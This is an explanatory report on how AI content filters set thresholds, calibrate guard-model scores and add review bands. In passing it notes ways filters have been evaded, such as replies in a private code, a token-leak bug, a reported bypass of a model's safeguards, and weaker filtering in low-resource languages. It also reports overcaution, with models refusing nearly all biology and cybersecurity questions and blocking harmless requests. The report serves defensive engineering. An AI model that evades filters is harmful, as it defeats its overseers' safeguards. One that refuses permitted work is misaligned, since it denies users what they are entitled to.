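# Content filters for AI models that scale scrutiny with classifier confidence and context

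## What a content filter does and the two errors it makes

A content filter for an AI model is software that checks what users send to the model, what the model produces, or both, and can block either. Its core is a classifier, a model that scores how likely text or code is to belong to a defined category, such as malware or instructions for making a weapon. Scores often range from 0 to 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any item that scores above it. The simplest filters can only block. A graduated filter has several thresholds and actions, so a doubtful request may get a second check, a warning or a partial answer, and only a plainly dangerous one is refused.

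A programmer might paste in some code and type "find the security flaws in this code". Most people who send this want to repair the flaws, but an intruder would type the same words. Suppose the classifier scores the request at 0.6. An allow-or-block filter with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse both the programmer and the intruder, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would answer both. A graduated filter can treat 0.6 as part of a review band, a range of scores between two thresholds where the system checks further before it decides. A stronger classifier might then read the code and the rest of the conversation. If the code is a web form and the user has asked for repairs, the system answers in full. If the user has been describing somebody else's server and how to get into it, the system refuses or passes the request to a less capable model.

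Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains the classifiers for its Fable 5 model to distinguish four classes of cybersecurity request: benign, low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and prohibited. (Dual-use means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.) Repairing an already identified flaw is benign. Finding a flaw that other widely available models could also find is low-risk dual use. Finding one that they would miss is high-risk dual use, and so is writing the code that exploits it. The right class for the programmer's request therefore depends on how well hidden the flaw is, which can't be determined from the wording of the request.

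### Where the filter sits

An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer. Input filters often target attempts to trick the model, according to Google's guidance for developers, while output filters catch harmful text that the model produces despite its safety training. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Fable 5 cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as the user's latest message, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

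Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put filters on both sides of a Claude model to keep it from giving out information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After every token (a word or piece of a word), their output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users could try to evade the output classifier by asking for a reply in a private code that looks harmless by itself, so the team trained the input classifier to catch requests that set up such codes. A filter also depends on the software around it. One tester seemed to have beaten an early version completely, until the team found that a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

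A filter differs from a model's own trained refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, points out that this training happens before release, whereas filtering happens when a user asks a question. Training changes what the model tends to write, but a filter leaves the model as it was. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When one of them blocks a response, it deletes the text and gives the model no feedback. To make a filter block less, an operator may only need to change a threshold, while making a model refuse less takes more training or new instructions.

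Sharma and colleagues measured how much the filter adds by testing it on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) of kinds they had kept out of the training data. The model alone refused 14% of these attempts, and the model with classifiers refused over 95%. The 14% figure measures how well the model's training resists attacks built to defeat it, and is a poor guide to how often the model would refuse a plainly worded dangerous request. On ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

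### Two errors and one threshold

A filter can go wrong by blocking or downgrading a harmless request, which is a false refusal, or by letting a harmful request or output through, which is a missed harm. Statisticians call the first kind of mistake a false positive (or Type I error) and the second a false negative (or Type II error). Three ratios describe how often a filter makes them:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
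- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

The next table shows an invented test in which a classifier scores 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. Only the threshold differs from row to row.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
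|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 990 | 10 | 2,000 | 99% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 950 | 50 | 100 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 5 | 70% | 0.005% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 nearly eliminates false flags but increases missed harms thirtyfold. No threshold in between eliminates both errors, because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. Requests like "Find the security flaws in this code" fall in the range where the scores overlap.

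The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal, with one point for each threshold. At a very high threshold the filter flags nothing, which puts the point at the bottom left. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right until the filter flags everything. A classifier that guesses at random traces the diagonal, while a good one climbs steeply along the left edge. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. This number can mislead for a filter with heavy traffic, because it covers the whole curve and such a filter can only use the narrow part at the left where false positives are rare.

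Changing the threshold moves a filter along its curve, trading one error for the other. Reducing both errors takes a better classifier, which has a different curve. The Fable 5 models offer approximate examples of both changes. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. If they are equally robust, Fable 5.2 has a better curve and not just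 a looser threshold, though a count of blocked requests does not separate false refusals from correct ones.

The false positive rate also depends on who decides what was harmless. In describing its biology safeguards, Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the scope the company set for it. If a virologist's ordinary question falls within that scope and is blocked, the classifier has worked correctly by Anthropic's definition, but this report counts the block as a false refusal. A developer's false positive rate can therefore be much lower than the one its users would report.

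### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is actually harmful. In the invented test it was about 1%, and at a threshold of 0.6 the classifier's precision was 950 out of 1,050, or 90%. Live traffic usually contains far less harm than a test set. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The same classifier at the same threshold now gives:

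- harmful exchanges: 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000
- correct flags: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- false flags: 0.1% of 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000
- precision: 950 ÷ (950 + 10,000) ≈ 8.7%

Fewer than one flag in eleven is correct, although the classifier is as good as before. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones so heavily that the tiny fraction flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones caught. To make half the flags correct while still catching 95% of harmful exchanges, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate about tenfold, to roughly 0.01%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases precision to about 58%, but lets 300 harmful exchanges through every day instead of 50.

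A flag need not mean a refusal. If it did, this service would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests a day to stop 950 harmful ones. But only about 0.1% of exchanges are flagged, so the operator can give each of them a slower, more compute-intensive check. In this design, called a cascade, a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes on only what it flags. The first classifier's threshold can be low, because a false flag at that stage takes some computing time and the user may never notice it.

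How many false flags an operator can tolerate also depends on what a flag triggers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. On 10 million conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean around 100,000 false flags. That would be intolerable if each flag caused a refusal, but here Claude has already responded, and the assessment includes a priority score so that human reviewers can start with the worst cases. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it does not account for misuse that both miss.

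### Confidence and stakes

A request can deserve closer scrutiny because the classifier is confident that it is harmful, or because the damage would be serious if it were. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, but many readers would find the second more severe. The filters it describes block content based on probability alone.

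Google's cloud service scores responses for the probability and severity of each category of harm. The filter blocked one sample response as dangerous content with a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of only 0.43. By default, the service blocks a response if either score reaches the level the developer has chosen. This guards against unlikely but severe harm, but it also causes more false refusals, since the filter can block content that is probably harmless if its severity score is high enough. For recent Gemini models, developers have to turn the filters on.

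A more capable model can also raise the stakes of a request whose score stays the same, because an attacker could do more with the answer. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request to look for flaws in code might therefore pass on an older model but be blocked on Fable 5. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they triggered on some harmless requests.

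### How social platforms came to graduated moderation

Social platforms faced the same choice between two errors years before AI chatbots did. Facebook at first relied on users to report posts, and its staff reviewed them one by one and removed those that broke the rules. In 2016 it adopted the strategy described in *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019), which was to remove posts that break the rules, reduce the spread of problematic posts that don't, and give people more information about what they are seeing. Reduction, which platforms also call demotion, typically targeted clickbait and misinformation. A demoted post stays up, but the ranking system shows it to fewer people.

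YouTube announced a similar policy in January 2019 for videos that came close to breaking its rules. By the end of that year, it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time, on average, watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. In *Do Not Recommend?*, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie notes that outsiders can hardly confirm this figure, because YouTube decides which videos belong in the category. Reddit's version, the quarantine, keeps a community open to people who seek it out but hides its posts from everyone else's front page and search results. Gillespie counts these measures as moderation in their own right, alongside age barriers, warning labels and the loss of advertising income, and argues that they escape scrutiny because public debate focuses on removal.

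This kind of demotion depends on how bad a post is. Grading by confidence came with automation. By 2020, Facebook's systems could automatically remove a post when they were nearly certain that it broke the rules, and they sent less certain cases to human reviewers (King and Gotimer, 2020, *How We Review Content*). Software ranked the reviewers' queue by how fast a post was spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation was, so a probable but trivial offence could wait behind a less certain but more dangerous one.

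In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. Truth on the Market (2025), a law and policy blog, quoted him calling this "a trade-off" and related it to Type I and Type II errors. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (updated July 2025), how far the company demotes a post may also depend on how confident its systems are, as well as how often the poster has broken the rules before, and Meta may adjust the demotion for a particular region or during a critical event.

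AI developers can use only part of this approach. A platform can show a doubtful post to fewer people until a reviewer checks it. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who is waiting for it, so the steps between allowing and blocking have to change the answer or the model that gives it. Most of these steps have to happen within seconds.

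## What a classifier's score means and how far it can be trusted

A graduated filter chooses its response by comparing a score with thresholds. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of harm, an operator could work out in advance how many harmless requests each threshold would block. Few classifiers' scores match the true frequency of harm that closely, and the gap varies with the kind of traffic, the language and the wording of the classifier's instructions.

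### How a guard model produces a score

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to act as a safety classifier for another model's inputs or outputs. It reads the request, and sometimes the response, together with an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, it gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. Software then discards every token except the two labels and turns their logits into a score:

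score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s)))

Here u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe". The right-hand form is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If u exceeds s by 2, the score is 0.88, and if it exceeds s by 5, the score is 0.993.

A guard can also score the text itself. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a request and measures how well it can reconstruct them under the label "unsafe" and then under "safe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods goes through the same sigmoid.

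Neither method guarantees a true probability. Training raises the logit of the correct label and can keep pushing the two logits apart even after a guard labels its training examples correctly, so scores cluster near 0 and 1. The score also depends on things other than harm. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama Guard a blank request, which scored about 0.25, and the single word "unsafe", which scored 0.82. When they replaced every model response with a blank, which can't be harmful, Llama Guard's average score for the response was 0.38 after harmless requests and 0.71 after harmful ones.

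Even the layout of the question can affect a model's answers. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose models to choose between (A) flagging the content and (B) not flagging it. When Hu swapped the two letters, the share of harmful items that Google's Gemma-2-9B missed in one set of moral judgements rose from 6% to 46%.

### Ranking and calibration

A classifier can rank items well but be poorly calibrated, or vice versa. It ranks well if harmful items score higher than harmless ones, which the area under the ROC curve measures. It is well calibrated if its scores match how often items are actually harmful, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful.

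A classifier that scores every harmful request between 0.95 and 0.99 and every harmless one between 0.80 and 0.90 ranks them perfectly, and a threshold of 0.92 would make no errors. But its scores can't be read as probabilities, since none of the requests it scores at 0.85 are harmful. An operator who set the threshold at 0.5, thinking that score meant even odds of harm, would block everything. Conversely, if half the requests in a test are harmful, a classifier that scores every request at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on that test but can't tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

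An operator who only needs to split traffic in two can use a classifier that ranks well and find a threshold by trial. Calibration matters when the operator wants to compare scores across categories, weigh them against the severity of a harm, or keep the same threshold after replacing the classifier.

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. The researcher sorts the classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Confidence here usually means confidence in the verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", so a score of 0.03 counts as a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.97.

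Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ all items) × |share correct − average confidence|

The next table works this out for 1,000 invented verdicts in three bins. Published studies use more bins, often 10 or 15.

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
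|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.098 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.123. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier's confidence is near 100% but about one in six of its predictions is wrong.

ECE weights each bin by its size, and nearly all live traffic is harmless and easy to recognise. A classifier can therefore have a tiny overall ECE while its scores are far off in the review band, where errors matter most to a filter. An overall ECE can also obscure a difference in calibration between harmful and harmless items. Hu found that Meta's general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence.

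### Temperature scaling and what it cannot repair

Temperature scaling is the usual fix for overconfidence. It divides the difference between the two logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. If T is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. At T = 4, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.27.

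Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, and no score crosses 0.5. If the operator moves the thresholds along with the scores, the filter blocks exactly what it blocked before, with the same false refusals and missed harms. But the operator can now read a threshold as a probability, at least for traffic like the examples used to fit the temperature.

A change in the base rate already breaks that reading. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on test data in which half the items are harmful, and the operator then runs it on traffic in which 1 item in 100 is harmful. If harmful and harmless items each look the same as before, the correct adjustment is to add a constant to every score's log-odds:

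new log-odds = old log-odds + log(new ratio of harmful to harmless) − log(old ratio)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The ratio of harmful to harmless has fallen from 1:1 to 1:99, so the odds become 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it cannot move a score across 0.5. LLaDA-Guard's scores need the same adjustment to the odds, since its sigmoid gives a probability only if safe and unsafe text are equally common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), on models built for fast decisions, recommends making this adjustment by shifting the log-odds, and warns that calibration degrades faster than accuracy when traffic changes.

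New kinds of content are harder to deal with because no simple formula predicts how the scores will move. One of the shifts that *UniGuard* (2026) distinguishes is a familiar format that carries a new type of tool or a new way of breaking the rules. A temperature fitted beforehand can help little in such cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted one on clear satellite images and applied it to cloudy ones, and one model's ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403. The temperature fitted on clear images held no information about clouds, and the same problem arises when a guard's temperature is fitted on ordinary requests and then applied to new jailbreaks.

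### What tests of guard models found

Before 2024, developers mostly judged guard models by how often their verdicts were right. Liu and colleagues then measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). For several guards, most verdicts had a confidence above 90%. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's verdicts were usually right, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. On jailbreak responses, WildGuard's ECE was 9% for one chatbot's text and 37% for another's.

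The team's fixes only partly worked. They fitted a temperature for each guard on one benchmark and applied it to the others, which lowered average ECE on requests by at most about two percentage points. They also tried contextual calibration, which measures a guard's bias on an empty input and corrects for it. This slightly helped five of the six guards on requests but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

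Later work changed how guards are trained instead of correcting their scores afterward. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give steadier verdicts when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Their calibration matched or beat that of the original guards with temperature scaling, although calibration was not a training goal. Lek and colleagues reported an ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, which predicts a verdict token in the usual way. These studies used different tests from the 2024 study, so their figures can't show how much guards in general have improved.

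Safety-Flag, which Hu released in September 2026, allows a fairer comparison because every model judges the same items. It draws 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, about 1,400 in all, and roughly half are harmful. The items include jailbreak prompts, veiled insults to social groups, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Hu tested six general-purpose models and four guard models, and recorded each verdict and its confidence.

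All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368. The best-fitting temperatures, which ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than Liu and colleagues achieved. The two studies scaled different kinds of model, which may partly explain the difference, but Hu also fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data came from the same pool. An operator's situation is like Hu's if it has a good sample of its own traffic, and closer to Liu's if it relies on a public benchmark.

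Safety-Flag also reports real cases in which a better-calibrated model was worse at ranking its verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest ECE of the six models, at 0.127, while Gemma-2-9B's was 0.168. But when Hu sent the least confident half of each model's verdicts to a hypothetical human reviewer, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma and only from 32% to 25% for OLMo. Gemma would benefit more from a review band because its low-confidence scores pick out more of its mistakes. The confidence that models stated on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but the token probabilities ranked errors better for all six.

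The comparison with guards leaves out the moral judgements, which lie outside what guards are for:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

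All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and were better calibrated. WildGuard and Aegis also missed fewer harms, although both were trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items. Google trained it to identify four harms (sexual content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech), and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories of harm. Lowering the threshold may not catch many of these items, because a classifier is unlikely to give high scores to harms outside its policy. Operators should therefore check which harms a guard was trained to identify, even if its false alarm rate is low.

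The average for general-purpose models combines very different error rates. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items, including a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. These are small open models, mostly from 2024. The newer GPT-5.4-mini flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones. All the items are in English, and half are harmful, a far larger share than in real traffic.

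### Scores in other languages

A threshold tuned in English usually gives worse results in other languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a text is toxic. The models answered the same items in English and 13 other languages. In the other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. For each model, the team found the threshold at which 5% of the accepted answers were wrong in English. At that threshold, 10% were wrong in Tamil.

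Results worsened more on safety questions than on most others. In Swahili, overconfidence on these questions was 11.6 points higher than in English, and accuracy at judging toxicity was 37 points lower. A filter that relies on confident verdicts would be least reliable in such cases, and its operators could not tell this from the scores.

Du and colleagues used 500 labelled examples per language to reset the thresholds, which brought average accuracy back to 94.9%. But reaching 95% accuracy in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English. In a graduated filter, the rest would fall into the review band, so Tamil speakers would face more second checks and longer waits. Fitting a separate temperature for each language lowered ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, but it could not restore the ranking, which had also got worse. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026)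 reports that translating the inputs narrows the gaps between languages.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three chat models that refused 88% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 44% in languages with little training text, such as Khmer and Yoruba. A harmfulness score computed from the models' internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in most of these languages, but harmful requests scored lower than they did in English, so a fixed threshold would miss more of them. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language often improved the results. A few examples may therefore be enough if the score still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. If that ranking weakens, as in Du's tests, changing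 the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

Commercial filters differ in how much they disclose about accuracy across languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reported a 42% improvement over the previous model across 40 languages, and 70% for languages such as Khmer and Swati. The chart behind these figures measures how well the model ranks content, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen for English will work in Khmer. Du and colleagues found that models scored higher on text translated by a language model than on human translations of the same items in all 23 comparisons, so a developer who machine-translates an English test set will probably underestimate a filter's errors in other languages.

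### Confidence and severity in commercial filters

Commercial filters report how confident the classifier is, how severe the harm would be, or both:

| Service | What it reports for each category | What the developer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Probability: negligible, low, medium or high | The probability level that triggers a block |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Probability and severity, each from 0 to 1 and in four levels | The level, and whether severity counts |
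| Microsoft Azure | Severity: 0 to 7, or safe, low, medium and high | The severity level that triggers a flag |
| OpenAI moderation | Confidence from 0 to 1, and a yes-or-no flag | Any rule the developer writes |

Google's levels are coarse. In Google's samples, a probability of 0.72 counts as medium and 0.95 as high. A developer who uses the levels can block high and let medium through, but can't choose the score at which medium becomes high. Google's pages are also inconsistent about whether severity counts by default in the cloud service. According to the current guide, it does, but *SafetySetting*, a reference page that Google no longer updates, gives probability alone as the default. Developers are better off setting the method explicitly.

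Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. "Some people just need to be slapped" rates 3 for violence, and a plan to phone in a bomb threat to a hospital, with the explosives ready, rates 7. Neither number measures the classifier's confidence. The "low" setting flags everything of low severity or above, so it is the strictest, although Microsoft labels it the least restrictive.

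The meaning of OpenAI's scores has changed over time. A forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes older OpenAI documentation, which warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". With the 2024 model, OpenAI announced that the scores now represented the probability of a violation more accurately and would be more consistent in future versions. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, describes them as the model's confidence and warns that developers who rely on them may need to recalibrate as the model changes. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. This score indicates high confidence that the picture shows violence, but doesn't measure whether seeing it would harm anyone.

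An unlikely but severe harm needs its own rule, as an invented example shows. One user asks for a rude limerick about a colleague, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that this is harassment. Another, apparently writing a screenplay, asks how to make a bomb threat to a hospital convincing, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.05 that the plan is real. If the operator counts the harm of the limerick as 1 and the harm of helping a real plan as 1,000, the expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the first request and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for the second. With a single threshold of 0.5, the filter would block the limerick and allow the hospital question. With a single threshold of 0.04, it would block both, but also a great many harmless requests.

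A better rule would send requests in the most severe categories to a second check at a score as low as 0.05. It should not refuse them outright, since 19 out of 20 would be harmless if the score is accurate. The calculation depends on how well calibrated the classifier is at low scores. If only 1 in 2,000 requests with that score were real plans, the expected harm would be 0.5, less than that of the limerick. Checking a rate that low takes many thousands of labelled examples, which few operators have.

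The commercial settings can only partly implement such a rule. The Gemini API doesn't use severity, though Google always blocks some harms, such as content that endangers children, regardless of the developer's settings. Google Cloud's combined method would catch the hospital request if the request's severity score were high enough, but it would block the response rather than check it further. Azure's severity level could also flag the request, but Azure gives no confidence score, so the developer can't tell doubtful cases from clear ones.

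OpenAI's categories allow a rough version of this, because a developer can set a lower threshold for "illicit/violent" than for "illicit". But the classifier seems to rank content least accurately in the most serious categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, where 1 is perfect, but no calibration figures. Harassment scores 0.83 and threatening harassment 0.64, while self-harm scores 0.84 and instructions for self-harm 0.67. Part of the difference may arise because this measure tends to fall as harmful examples become rarer. Whatever the cause, a low threshold in these categories would produce many false flags, which is another reason to respond to a flag with a further check instead of a refusal.

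## How thresholds are set

Operators seldom know how likely each request is to be harmful or how bad each kind of mistake would be. If they did, they could calculate the best thresholds with a few lines of algebra. The algebra is still useful because it shows which way to move a threshold when a harm gets worse or a second check gets cheaper. Operators who can't quantify the harm can fix the rate of one kind of mistake and accept the resulting rate of the other.

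### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, F the cost of a false refusal and M the cost of a missed harm. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is pM. The filter should block when blocking costs less:

(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M)

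If blocking a harmless request is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the threshold is 0.5. If allowing a harmful request is 100 times worse, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the filter should block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. Roughly 99 out of 100 requests just above that threshold would be harmless.

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so it needs calibrated scores. If a classifier ranks exchanges well but its scores aren't calibrated, the operator can apply the same costs to the results of a labelled test instead. The next table does this for the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them harmful, at the three thresholds from this report's first table. A false refusal costs 10 throughout.

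| Threshold | Missed harms per day | False refusals per day | Total cost if M = 1,000 | Total cost if M = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 200,000 | 2,010,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 10,000 | 150,000 | 5,100,000 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 500 | 305,000 | 30,005,000 |

If a missed harm has a weight of 1,000, the middle threshold gives the lowest weighted total of errors. Raising that weight to 100,000 makes the lowest threshold the best choice, although it refuses 190,000 more harmless requests a day to catch 40 more harmful ones.

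### Adding a review step

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify a doubtful item. Statisticians call this the reject option. In a content filter, a rejected item goes to review, which may end in an answer or a refusal.

Suppose a review costs R and the reviewer is always right. Review is then cheaper than allowing the request when R < pM, and cheaper than blocking it when R < (1 − p)F. These conditions give the two edges of the review band:

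- lower threshold: R/M
- upper threshold: 1 − R/F

With M = 1,000, F = 10 and R = 1, the thresholds are 0.001 and 0.9. The table shows the expected loss from each action for five requests.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Review | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.0 | Allow |
| 0.005 | 5 | 1 | 9.95 | Review |
| 0.05 | 50 | 1 | 9.5 | Review |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1 | 5 | Review |
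| 0.95 | 950 | 1 | 0.5 | Block |

Without a review step, the filter would block the third request, although 19 out of 20 requests like it are harmless. Review is worthwhile only if R is below FM/(F + M), which is 9.9 here. Above that, the review band disappears and the filter uses a single threshold.

M affects only the lower threshold and F only the upper one. If M rose tenfold, the lower threshold would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 and the upper one would stay at 0.9. A more serious harm would therefore increase the number of reviews but not the number of automatic refusals.

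That result depends on a perfect reviewer. Suppose the reviewer, whether a person or a stronger classifier, misses 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. The expected cost of a review becomes 1 + 100p + 0.5(1 − p), and the band shrinks to between about 0.0017 and 0.078. The upper threshold falls because the reviewer now lets through one in ten of the harmful requests in the band. A higher M would lower it further. A developer who fears a catastrophic harm and doubts the reviewer therefore has reason to refuse requests that are probably harmless.

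The calculation also depends on scores being accurate at very low probabilities, and few operators have enough labelled examples to check this. It treats each request separately, although a determined attacker will rephrase a refused request and try again.

### Targets for refusals and detection

Nobody can credibly quantify the harm that might result from a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon. When the harm of missing a dangerous request (M) is much larger than the harm of blocking a legitimate one (F), overestimating M tenfold makes the blocking threshold about ten times too low. Developers can avoid estimating M by setting a target error rate instead.

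The simplest target is a refusal rate on ordinary traffic. The operator scores a large sample of recent requests, decides what share the filter may flag, say 0.1%, and sets the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds. Almost all the traffic is harmless, so the share flagged is close to the false positive rate and nobody has to label the sample. The operator then measures how many harmful test requests the filter catches, and accepts the result. Zhang and colleagues report a figure of this form for Claude's self-assessment, which caught 78% of flagged conversations at a false positive rate of 1%.

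A threshold set to flag 0.1% of a sample of requests will keep flagging about 0.1% if traffic stays the same, and larger samples make the rate more accurate. In a sample of 10,000 requests, only ten lie above the threshold, so the true rate will typically differ from the target by about a third. With a million requests, the typical error is about 3% of the target. Setting the threshold this way doesn't limit how much harm the filter misses, and it limits refusals only on average.

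A filter can meet an overall target of 5% while blocking nearly everything a biologist asks, because an average can hide large differences between users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch announcement of June 2026, reports the figure of under 5% of sessions as an early result and does not call it a target. Testers who asked other questions found higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the firm's index to a less capable model, most of them science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

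The opposite approach fixes the detection rate. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that when a test between two hypotheses must keep one kind of error below a set rate, it makes the fewest errors of the other kind by comparing the likelihood ratio with a constant. For a filter, this ratio is how many times more likely a given request is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If a classifier's scores rank requests by this ratio, no other rule that catches 99% of harmful requests will refuse fewer harmless ones than a score threshold set to catch 99%.

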